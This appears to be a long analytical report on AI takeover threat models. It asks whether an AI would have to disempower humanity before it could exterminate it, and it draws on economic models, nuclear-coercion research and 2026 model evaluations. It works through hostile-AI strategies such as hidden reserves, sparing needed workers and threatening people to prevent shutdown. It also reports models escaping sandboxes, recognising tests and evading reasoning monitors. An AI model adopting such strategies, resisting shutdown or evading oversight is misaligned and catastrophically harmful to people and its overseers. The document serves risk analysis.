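Cotra writes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed every last person, because otherwise they would be "taking themselves down with us". This supports the best argument that disempowerment must come before extermination. A self-sufficient AI would run the mines, power grids, factories and robots, and so control what armies and governments depend on. Humanity would therefore have lost much of its power before anyone died. Secrecy lets an AI avoid retaliation, but an AI that nobody suspects still needs electricity, so secrecy doesn't defeat this argument.

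But the argument restricts when the last people can die, and the order claim is about when the first ones do. Let *A* be the moment the AI becomes self-sufficient, and *R* the time its machines would last after the final death. An AI that wants to survive needs

*A* ≤ *F* + *R*

together with enough workers or machines to keep it running until then. To reach the order claim, *L* < *S*, one would have to show that the AI must become self-sufficient before it starts killing, and that humanity has lost its power to resist by the time it does. Neither of these follows.

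A hidden reserve of machines makes *R* longer. Suppose an AI has a few small data centres with their own solar panels, a warehouse of spare parts and some robots. Governments still control their armies and could destroy the reserve if they knew where it was. If the AI can run on the reserve for fifteen years, it can start killing people while most of the rebuilding is still to be done. This would be a huge gamble, because fifteen years might not be enough if Lee is right that restarting chip production could take decades even with billions of people available. The AI might do better by making older, simpler chips or salvaging good ones from abandoned data centres.

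Surviving workers allow *A* to come after *S*. Tens of millions of people are less than 1% of the world's population, so on Cotra's guess an AI could in principle kill 99% and still have enough workers. It would need the right ones, though. If a disease killed 99% of people at random and only 20 people knew how to maintain some essential machine, the chance that at least one of them survived would be

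1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If a thousand people knew how to do a job that the AI's machines depend on, some of them would almost certainly survive an attack. Skills that only a few people have could be lost, so the AI would have to learn those itself, or protect the people who had them, before it attacked. Survivors would also need farmers, doctors and transport, which raises the number of people the AI would have to spare.

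Cotra asks how much easier it would be for an AI to keep its machines running if it could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks that would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but would still take tens of millions of people in many places. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. People who keep an AI running under threat have lost much of their power, but they might not have lost it until months after the first deaths. Before then, governments might have been able to destroy the AI's data centres.

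A third possibility is that the AI is already self-sufficient, but people still have the power to resist. AI systems might run nearly every mine, factory and power station while courts can still order a shutdown and the armed forces still obey elected governments. The AI would no longer need human labour, so *A* would have passed. But if officers learned the truth on the first day of an attack, they could bomb the main data centres and chip factories with weapons they already had.

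How much this matters depends on how long people could keep fighting. Armies need fuel, ammunition and repairs, which in this world come from machines the AI runs. People might be able to carry out one devastating raid but not a long war, and the raid might also cut off their own food. If the AI had copies and factories everywhere, even a well-aimed raid might achieve little, and legal control would be of almost no use. The order claim would be close to true for that AI, but false for one that depended on a few dozen sites.

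Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep it firmly under control while still depending on humans for some physical tasks. A takeover could therefore come years before the AI could safely kill everyone, as *AI 2027* describes.

### When a dependent AI gains from keeping people alive

An AI that still needs human labour loses some of it by killing people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people produce. In the case most relevant here, the AI is too strong for people to punish or escape. It can seize everything at once, or it can choose what Thompson calls taxation, taking a smaller amount each year and leaving people enough to keep producing.

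Let *S*ₐ be what the AI gets from seizing everything in the first year, *s*ₐ what it gets in each later year if it does so, and *T*ₐ what it gets each year from taxation. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a gain next year relative to the same gain now. The AI prefers to tax people if

*δ*(*S*ₐ − *s*ₐ) ≥ *S*ₐ − *T*ₐ

For example, if seizure brings 100 in the first year and 10 a year afterwards, and taxation brings 40 every year, the AI taxes people if *δ* is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough.

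The result depends on people producing something the AI can't easily get without them. If robots could do nearly everything, keeping people alive might bring the AI only 1 a year, while killing them would free land and materials worth 100 once. *δ* would then have to be at least 0.99 for the AI to gain at least as much by keeping them alive. Thompson argues that even a much more capable AI would leave simple work to people, because it could better spend its own time on harder problems. That helps people only if their work is worth more to the AI than the land, food and energy they use.

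An AI can also be patient by nature and still act impatiently. Suppose it values next year's gain at 0.95 of this year's but sees a 50% chance that its developer will delete it before then. Next year's gain is then worth only 0.475 of this year's to it, so in the first example it would seize everything.

People have some bargaining power even against an AI that gets only one chance to take from them. In another version of the model, they produce just enough to live on until the AI pays in advance, since it "cannot steal that which does not yet exist". The AI pays if it would rather receive the later delivery than ignore them.

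Thompson's model leaves out an important motive. Its AI can trade, steal or tax, but it can't kill people to stop them from punishing it. In the simplest version, governments can fine the AI or limit its electricity, and the threat of punishment makes it trade honestly as long as people lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it. A real AI in that position might weigh the value of human labour against the safety it would gain by destroying the governments. U3, the AI in Clymer's scenario, makes roughly this choice and keeps some people as workers.

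In the model, people are also less protected from disempowerment than from death. People who hand over part of everything they make to a ruler they can't resist have lost control of their future, even if the ruler has good reasons to keep them healthy. A patient AI that needs labour and is strong enough to take control may do better by ruling people this way than by killing them.

### An AI that doesn't care whether it survives

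None of these reasons for restraint applies to an AI that wants people dead and doesn't care what happens to it afterwards. It needs to keep running only until it has killed everyone, or until a process it has started can do so without it, so it doesn't need to be self-sufficient. People can still stop it by destroying its servers before that point, but threatening to do so won't deter it.

An AI's own attack might also stop it. If the people who run the grid fall ill in the first weeks, the power may fail before the AI can hunt down the survivors. An indifferent AI that depends on people might therefore be able to kill billions of people but not everyone.

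AI Impacts doubts that such an AI would have much reason to kill. The usual argument is that an AI with long-term goals would want resources and security, and that people would be in its way. An AI without long-term goals has less need for either. AI Impacts admits that this doesn't rule out the danger, since some humans choose to destroy others and themselves.

The reply is persuasive for AIs that would kill to gain something later. It doesn't cover goals that the deaths themselves would satisfy. A member of an apocalyptic sect might deliberately give an AI such a goal, or an AI told to end human suffering might decide to do so by killing everyone. These goals seem much rarer than ordinary goals that surviving would help an AI achieve, but nobody has a sound way to estimate how rare.

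Some researchers hope that AIs with short-term preferences would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an AI that doesn't care about the future loses nothing by ruining it. But an AI that cared only about the next hour would gain nothing from a plague that took months, so the danger comes from an AI that cares about the future just long enough to finish the killing.

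An AI that does want to survive could also behave similarly. It might overestimate its ability to run a power grid and discover its mistake only after everyone who could help was dead. Or it might expect its developer to delete it soon, in which case even a few more years on its existing chips would be an improvement.

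## Does the ability to kill everyone bring power over the living?

An AI with a weapon that could kill everyone might prefer to use it to threaten people into obeying. If such threats reliably worked, the capability claim would be true, because any AI able to exterminate humanity could also rule it. Nuclear weapons are the closest historical comparison, and states that have them have often failed to make much weaker states obey.

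### Stopping people from acting and making them act

Deterrence uses a threat to keep people from doing something, while compellence uses a threat to make them do something. An AI that threatens people so that they won't switch it off is trying to deter them, and one that threatens them so that they'll hand over their power stations is trying to compel them. Downes and Glaser (2024) report in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that theorists have long argued that compellence is harder than deterrence, and that statistical studies have found the same. Ruling people requires a lot of compellence, because a ruler needs them to work and to give up their weapons.

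Compellence has four requirements. The target must understand the demand and believe the threat. It must also believe that obeying will bring safety, since otherwise it gains nothing by giving in. Whoever makes the threat must be able to check whether the target has obeyed.

In October 1969, President Nixon ordered a nuclear alert, hoping to make the Soviet Union press North Vietnam to settle the war. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons circled over the polar ice. But Nixon wanted the Soviets to notice the alert and the American public not to, so he kept it so limited that it looked like a bluff. He also failed to link it clearly to his demand, so the Soviets had to guess its purpose.

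In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy did much better. He demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle its missiles in Cuba and remove them under United Nations supervision, and he raised the alert level of American forces. Cuba refused to admit inspectors, but the Americans could check the removal from the air and at sea. Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed the missiles.

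An AI could easily explain what it wanted. Checking would be harder, because missiles on an island are few and large, whereas an AI that ruled billions of people would have to know what was happening in every barracks and factory. A weapon that kills everyone also can't single out the disobedient. If 195 governments each had a 99% chance of obeying, independently of one another, the chance that all of them obeyed would be only

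0.99^195 ≈ 14%

In practice, governments that wanted to live would pressure the others, which would improve those odds, but no country could make itself safe just by obeying.

### How often nuclear powers get their way

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help states to compel others, and concluded in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that they don't. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, gives the evidence in more detail. It uses a dataset that Sechser introduced in *Militarized Compellent Threats*, with 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Some cases had several challengers, so the dataset contains 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs.

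They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force:

| Challenger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Has nuclear weapons and faces a target without them | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

After Sechser and Fuhrmann adjusted for the stakes, conventional strength and other factors, the estimated success rates for threats were 29% for states with nuclear weapons and 41% for states without them. That gap could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. They still found no advantage for nuclear states when they counted partial compliance or limited fighting as success.

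Nuclear weapons didn't help the United States free its embassy hostages in Tehran, or help South Africa stop its neighbours from supporting the African National Congress. Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons for such failures. Nuclear weapons are bad for seizing things, because they tend to destroy whatever the attacker wants. Using them would turn other countries against the attacker. And the attacker's own survival is rarely at stake, so the target doubts that the attacker would accept these consequences.

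Only the first reason clearly applies to an AI. A disease, like a bomb, can't occupy a city, but nuclear states can also threaten to use other forces. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional threats in nuclear crises, recounts Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's warning that he would answer each American division sent to Germany with two of his own. However, an AI might not care about its reputation, and its own survival might be at stake, so its threats could be more believable than those of the nuclear powers in the dataset.

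### Why Kroenig found the opposite

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same journal issue, Kroenig (2013) argued that nuclear superiority does help states win crises. A state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a greater risk of one and hold out longer. He studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. In a blog post from the same year, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, he reported that states with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53% of the time, and states with the smaller one 15% of the time.

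The two studies measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with non-nuclear states and ask whether the target of a threat gave in. Kroenig compares nuclear states with one another and asks whether each achieved its goals, which could include deterring the other side. A state can also achieve its goals by fighting or without making a threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of the crises in the database he uses involved no coercive threat. For example, the database lists the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union.

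Kroenig replies that it is often hard to tell deterrence from compellence. In 1962, Kennedy was defending the status quo if that meant a Cuba without missiles, but trying to change it if the missiles were already part of it. Kroenig also distrusts the other dataset because, in some analyses, weaker states appear to be better at coercion, which he finds absurd. But a strong state might demand a whole province where a weak one would demand a village. If each got its way half the time, their success rates would be equal even though the strong state gained far more.

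Later work has mostly counted against Kroenig. *Survivability Not Superiority*, a reanalysis of his data, finds that his result disappears under other reasonable choices about coding and statistics. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* (Fanlo and Sukin, 2023) finds that the state with the larger arsenal tends to win when the two arsenals are similar in size, but has no advantage when they are very unequal. A much weaker state usually gives in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence, so the weak states that do enter crises are the ones willing to run terrible risks. If an AI demanded that humanity permanently disarm, most governments would probably think their existence was at stake whether they complied or refused.

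### The few threats that were really nuclear

Most of the threats in these datasets did not involve nuclear weapons, even when the state making them had some. Downes and Glaser count only ten cases since 1945 in which a state backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat. They judge that three succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, Kennedy's in 1962, and one of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

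Downes and Glaser expect superior weapons to matter most when the threat comes as a surprise, a distinction they keep in the 2026 published version of *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. A country that knows it might face a nuclear threat can back down early, so the countries that stay in the dispute tend to be determined. A country that hasn't anticipated the threat has had no chance to back down, and must suddenly take the weapons into account. In the draft's list, two of the four threats involving surprise succeeded, compared with one of the other six. These numbers are tiny, but an AI with a secret weapon would be making a surprise threat, so its chances might be better than Sechser and Fuhrmann's averages suggest.

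Japan in 1945 is the most worrying precedent. After destroying Hiroshima, the United States threatened to drop more atomic bombs, and within days Japan gave up its empire and accepted occupation. But the Soviet Union had just entered the war, and the Allies, like the Germans at Rotterdam, had an army to enforce the surrender. The Allies had also said they didn't intend to enslave the Japanese or destroy their nation, and people might not believe an AI that said the same.

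Melos, a small island that Athens threatened in 416 BC, is a better example of how being able to kill people does not always make them obey. A reader commenting on Kroenig's first post in the debate pointed out that the Melians refused to submit although Athens was far stronger. The Athenians eventually killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

### What an AI gives up by making a threat

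An AI that makes a threat gives up some of the secrecy that protects a covert attacker, because the threat reveals that someone has a weapon and wants something. The AI might stay anonymous, but a demand to keep certain data centres running would point to an AI. A nuclear state loses much less by making threats, because its enemies already know about its missiles and still can't stop them.

The AI would also have to prove that its weapon worked. If it demonstrated or explained the weapon, people could start preparing defences, but without proof they might think it was bluffing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that greater capabilities may not solve such problems, because bargaining often fails when each side has reasons to keep information private. A very intelligent AI might find better ways to prove what it could do, but people would know that it had reason to exaggerate.

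Let *u* be the chance that an attack works without warning, *v* the chance that it works after a threat has put people on guard, and *c* the chance that people obey the threat. Suppose the AI attacks if they refuse, and values ruling people as much as killing them. Threatening them is then the better choice if

*c* + (1 − *c*)*v* > *u*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has a 60% chance of killing everyone if it comes as a surprise (*u*) and a 10% chance if it follows a warning (*v*). If the AI valued ruling people and killing them equally, people would have to be at least 56% likely to obey for a threat to be worth making. If it valued ruling them twice as much, 26% would be enough. An AI whose weapon would work just as well after a warning loses nothing by threatening first, so the conflict between secrecy and threats matters most for weapons that depend on surprise.

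### Believing both the threat and the promise

To rule by threatening to kill everyone, an AI has to persuade people that it will kill them if they resist and spare them if they obey. Whether they believe this depends largely on what they think the AI prefers:

| What the AI prefers, from best to worst | Would people believe the threat? | Would they believe the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient people, people who resist, dead people | No | Yes |
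| Obedient people, dead people, people who resist | Yes | Yes |
| Dead people, obedient people, people who resist | Yes | No |

The ability to kill everyone gives an AI a workable threat only if living people are useful to it but not essential. An AI that needs human labour to keep its machines running would usually destroy itself by killing everyone, so people would have little reason to believe the threat. An AI that has robots for every job and wants the land people live on would be willing to carry out the threat, but people would expect to die even if they obeyed, so they might as well fight.

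An AI that depended on people might threaten to kill only some of them. In 1945 the United States could destroy one Japanese city and still threaten others, but an AI whose weapon was a disease that spread everywhere couldn't limit the punishment. It might instead claim that the disease could escape by accident if the dispute continued. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance", and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the AI would deliberately destroy itself. Sechser and Fuhrmann find that leaders seldom use such tactics because they dislike giving up control, and a dependent AI might be just as cautious.

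Clymer's U3 partly avoids both problems by offering vaccines in return for surrender. U3 loses little by withholding a vaccine, and it can reward one country without rewarding another. But this requires the ability to make and deliver vaccines as well as the ability to kill.

### Bargaining with an AI

The most direct application of theories of war to this subject is by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, published in 2025. It considers AIs about as powerful as humanity whose goals conflict with ours. He uses a model in which two sides divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, one side wins everything that is left, but the war destroys a share *d*. If the AI has a chance *p* of winning, it expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war, and humanity expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both sides prefer peace if the AI's share lies between

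*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

For example, if each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, both prefer any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60%. The width of this range equals *d*, the share war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Goldstein doesn't discuss an AI that threatens to kill everyone, but his model suggests why such a threat could be powerful. People would get almost nothing from a war that killed them all, so they should be willing to accept almost any settlement they trusted. On this view, an AI able to exterminate humanity would have a strong bargaining position, and its difficulty would be convincing people that it would keep an agreement.

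Goldstein gives several reasons why that could be hard. People can't easily measure what an AI could do in a war, especially since no such war has happened. Many also assume that an AI will always be a tool, and may not take its threat seriously. Human enemies often limit wars by holding something of each other's hostage, such as cities, but an AI may have no cities or civilians to threaten. It may also be unclear where its demands would stop. Two armies may both treat a river as a border, but people who had given an AI one power station would have no obvious reason to think it wouldn't ask for another.

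The worst obstacle may be that AIs improve. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning a war today and a 90% chance next year. The pot is worth 1 in each year, and war destroys 20% of it in both. By fighting now, people can expect

2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44

over the two years. If they make a deal instead, the most the AI can offer them now is the entire pot. Next year, however, it will expect 0.72 from war and so accept nothing less, leaving people at most 0.28. The best possible deal therefore gives them 1.28 in total. They do better by fighting now even if the AI offers them everything it has. The AI could keep the peace only by somehow binding itself not to use its later strength.

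The same problem undermines an AI's promise to spare people who obey. The AI may need their labour today but not once better robots arrive. A government that understood this might obey to gain a few years in which to prepare an attack.

Bargaining models are also less useful when an AI is very weak or very strong. A weak AI has nothing to bargain with, and Goldstein compares conflict with a vastly stronger one to people stepping on anthills. A reader who commented on the online summary of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* compared AI doom to a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. A vastly stronger AI could probably disarm people by force, so its power over them wouldn't depend on threats.

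### Threatening only to be left alone

An AI in between might do better with a smaller demand. It could threaten to kill people if they tried to switch it off. They could obey by doing nothing, and the AI would know they had obeyed because it was still running. The threat would also be more believable, even if the AI needed human labour, because an AI about to be deleted would have little left to lose. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear weapons can deter attacks on a state's survival but rarely compel anyone.

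This kind of deterrence is weak if switching off the AI would also stop the attack, because people would then have a strong reason to switch it off without warning. The AI would need a weapon that would still work after its servers were shut down, much as a nuclear state needs missiles that can survive a first strike. People would also have to believe that the weapon would still work before they decided whether to shut the AI down.

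The threat could provoke the shutdown it was meant to prevent. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models people choosing whether to trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI choosing whether to cooperate or fight. When the AI's incentive to confront people is strong enough, conflict is the only stable outcome. The paper suggests that this incentive grows if the AI expects people to attack. An AI that announced it could kill everyone would frighten people into considering an attack, which would give it a stronger reason to strike first.

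If the deterrent held, the AI could gain time to build other kinds of power. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review by the Arms Control Association, describes how a nuclear state can seize ground and then rely on its victims' fear of escalation to keep them from fighting back, as Russia did in Ukraine. An AI might similarly buy land, build factories and make robots while warning people not to interfere. People might not think any single step was worth risking extinction to stop. After enough steps, the AI could have its own army and economy, and people would have lost their power to resist without anyone having died.

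This is the best argument that the ability to kill everyone leads to control over the living. But even if no government dared to shut the AI down, people could still destroy its machines if they accepted the terrible consequences, so by the test used earlier they wouldn't yet be disempowered. The weapon would protect the AI while it built its factories, but the AI would still have to know how to build them or persuade people to do it. An AI that could do neither might be safe from shutdown for years and still be unable to command anyone.

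## Which capabilities decide when each danger arrives?

AIs could acquire the power to kill before the power to rule, or the other way round, and the order decides which danger comes first. Five broad capabilities cover most of what the attacks and takeovers discussed so far require:

- lethal means, the ability to cause deaths on the scale of billions;
- concealment, the ability to hide an attack or its author until people can no longer interrupt it;
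- political control, the ability to rule, disarm or confine living people without killing many of them;
- pursuit of survivors, the ability to find and kill the people a first strike misses;
- self-sufficiency, the ability to keep running without human labour.

The table compares these with four outcomes. The last two columns assume an AI that wants to survive.

| Capability | Mass killing by an AI indifferent to its survival | Disempowerment with few deaths | Extermination by direct attack | Extermination after disempowerment |
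|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal means | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Concealment | Needed (disputed) | Not needed (disputed) | Needed (disputed) | Not needed (disputed) |
| Political control | Not needed | Needed | Not needed (disputed) | Needed |
| Pursuit of survivors | Not needed | Not needed | Needed (disputed) | Not needed (disputed) |
| Self-sufficiency | Not needed | Not needed | Needed (disputed) | Needed (disputed) |

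### How the dates combine

A route to an outcome opens when an AI acquires the last capability the route needs, called the binding capability. If several routes lead to the same outcome, that outcome becomes possible when the first route opens.

Suppose, using invented years, that AIs acquire lethal means in year 2, concealment in year 3, political control in year 5, pursuit of survivors in year 7 and self-sufficiency in year 8. Mass killing by an indifferent AI needs lethal means and concealment, so it becomes possible in year 3. Disempowerment with few deaths needs political control, so it becomes possible in year 5. Extermination has two routes, and each opens in the latest of the years listed for it:

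Direct attack: max(2, 3, 7, 8) = 8

After disempowerment: max(2, 5, 8) = 8

Extermination therefore becomes possible in year 8 by either route, and self-sufficiency is the binding capability for both. Changing one number at a time gives quite different results:

| Case | Mass killing | Disempowerment with few deaths | Extermination by direct attack | Extermination after disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
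| Original years | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Self-sufficiency in year 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Political control in year 10 | 3 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

If AIs become self-sufficient in year 4 and can gain political control in year 5, extermination becomes possible in year 5, because political control was the last capability they needed to kill everyone afterwards. A direct attack can't succeed until year 7, when AIs can pursue survivors. Between years 5 and 7, an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity and survive would have to disempower people first. From year 7, it could do that or attack directly. The claim that disempowerment must come first could therefore be true of one generation of AIs but not the next.

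If political control arrives in year 10 and the other capabilities arrive in their original years, direct extermination becomes possible in year 8, two years before disempowerment with few deaths. In year 8, an AI could kill everyone but could not rule, disarm or confine them while they lived, so the capability claim fails in this case. This shows only that the claim is not logically guaranteed, since real AIs might never develop so unevenly.

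The rule also shows which delays would help. In the original case, delaying AIs' ability to pursue survivors by a year does not delay extermination, because they would still be waiting for self-sufficiency. Delaying self-sufficiency by a year delays extermination by a year. When self-sufficiency arrives in year 4, delaying political control by three years delays extermination by only two, because a direct attack becomes possible in year 7.

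In reality, capabilities arrive gradually. A weapon might be able to kill a billion people years before it could kill eight billion, so the year given for lethal means could differ between columns. An AI might also lose lethal means it already had if governments installed the air filters and sensors that Buterin recommends.

An AI also doesn't need every capability at the start of an attack. It could release a disease in year 3 and develop the other capabilities while the survivors struggled, as U3 does in Clymer's story. The dates in the table are when an AI could finish, but an early attack might delay the later stages by killing engineers the AI still needed.

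### Which entries are disputed

Concealment has little effect on these dates. An indifferent AI might not need it if its attack worked faster than people could respond, or if it struck from a base that nobody dared to attack. Mass killing would then be possible in year 2. Some takeovers need concealment, such as the one in *AI 2027*, where the AIs hide their aims until they are in charge, but gradual disempowerment could happen in plain sight. Adding concealment to either disempowerment column wouldn't change its date, because the ability to conceal arrives before political control.

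Pursuit can matter more. An attack that reached everyone at once, or made the whole planet too hot for people to survive, would leave nobody to pursue. This makes no difference in the original case, because self-sufficiency still arrives in year 8. But if self-sufficiency arrives in year 4, removing the need for pursuit brings direct extermination forward from year 7 to year 4. Direct extermination then comes a year before disempowerment with few deaths, so the capability claim fails even though political control arrives on its original date.

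An AI in control might also need to be able to hunt people down, though this is debatable. A government can register and confine people before killing them, as the Germans did in the Netherlands, but some people would probably escape. If the AI had to hunt for them, extermination after disempowerment could not happen before year 7 in the case where self-sufficiency arrives in year 4.

The self-sufficiency entries affect the original dates most. An AI with a hidden reserve of machines might kill everyone before it is self-sufficient and finish rebuilding later. If we remove the self-sufficiency requirement from both columns, extermination after disempowerment becomes possible in year 5 and direct extermination in year 7. If we remove any other single requirement instead, the earliest possible extermination is still in year 8.

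Someone who accepts the order claim would mark political control as "needed" in the direct attack column, reasoning that people would defeat any attacker they still had the power to resist. On that view, extermination could never become possible before disempowerment with few deaths. The main reason to leave the entry as "not needed" is that an attack could be anonymous.

The capability claim could still be true if gaining one capability tends to lead to gaining another. Lethal means might lead to political control through threats, or self-sufficiency might lead to it through the economy. In the case where political control arrives in year 10, either connection would bring it forward to year 8 or earlier, and the capability claim would hold.

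Robots that can find every survivor don't necessarily provide a third connection, even though they could presumably capture people as well as kill them. They might be able to hunt down scattered communities after their societies have collapsed, yet be unable to do the much harder job of disarming the American and Chinese armies while those armies still have fuel, satellites and officers.

### Lethal means in 2026

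AI companies have begun to measure some of these capabilities, usually to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for novel ones. It treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In November 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable released model, had not reached CB-2.

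The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence from Anthropic's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model. Participants worked with the model on two scenarios, and 13 of 16 in one and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But none of the reports scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. This evidence suggests that the model makes experts much faster but still has poor judgement. Thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind.

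MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* points out that the same decision for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, depended heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since May. Evaluations that need many experts are hard to repeat for every new model, and new models were arriving every couple of months.

Anthropic also changed the definition of CB-2 in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover an AI that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift, but says they don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the stricter wording, but it makes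 it harder to say when lethal means arrive, because the same model might meet the old definition but not the new one.

There is a further gap between CB-2 and lethal means in the table. CB-2 concerns whether a model can supply the expertise a well-resourced human team lacks. A misaligned AI acting for itself would also need the team, or robots that could do its work, so it might pass CB-2 some time before it could kill anyone without willing or deceived human helpers.

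### Hacking and concealment in 2026

OpenAI calls its highest threshold for hacking Critical. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach this threshold. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI later put two more models at the same level, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

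Hacking bears on more than one row of the table. An AI that could break into well-protected systems might read investigators' messages, copy itself to new servers or corrupt the software that detects outbreaks. These abilities would help with concealment and, to some extent, with political control, though breaking into a ministry's computers wouldn't by itself make the ministry obey the AI.

Anthropic's August risk report leaves hacking out of its main threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Thezvi understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but finds the omission odd. The argument is reasonable if hacking is considered only as a way of killing people, but weaker if hacking could provide the concealment needed to use some other weapon.

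Anthropic examines concealment more directly. Its case that its models are safe begins with the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). The report also lists as a limitation that Anthropic may have underestimated these capabilities. By November the claim had become a little harder to defend. Thezvi reports that Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, though Anthropic didn't think they were strong enough to undermine its argument.

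Some other evidence looks reassuring at first. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate a program from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

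This test measures how often a model chooses to break out, which may be weak evidence of whether it could. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could get the same 3.1% as one that has no interest in escaping.

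According to thezvi, OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. This is probably the clearest sign published in 2026 of progress towards concealment, but hiding who caused an epidemic from thousands of investigators would be much harder.

### Losing control and political control

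The 2026 International AI Safety Report discusses "loss of control", which can mean much less than disempowerment. Axios' summary of the report lists five abilities that AI systems would still have to improve for that to happen. Two of them, hiding their actions and evading oversight, are forms of concealment. None is the ability to win over officials, command soldiers or keep a population obedient. An AI with all five abilities could escape its developer for good without governing anyone.

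The report appeared in February 2026, so its judgement that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control predates Astra and Mythos 5.2. Later evidence on hacking and evading monitors is relevant to some of the five abilities the report lists, but it doesn't show that the newer models have all of them.

Anthropic's August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6.2 Astra concern cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and AI self-improvement. Neither list has a separate threshold for political control. The companies may catch an AI that tries to manipulate its overseers through their work on misalignment, but they could clear a model on every threshold without finding out whether the model could take over a government from inside.

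In the original case above, political control determines when disempowerment becomes possible but not when extermination does. If self-sufficiency arrives in year 4, political control determines when each becomes possible.

### Faster research brings some dates forward

Both companies also measure how much AI contributes to building better AI. AI research is not one of the five capabilities, but it could change how quickly AIs acquire them.

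Anthropic's threshold has two versions. A model meets the first if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic meets the second if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and continuing the trend must be likely to accelerate progress further.

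By late 2026 the pace was close to that threshold. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, found that the company's benchmark scores had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share very uncertain.

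Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but says the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

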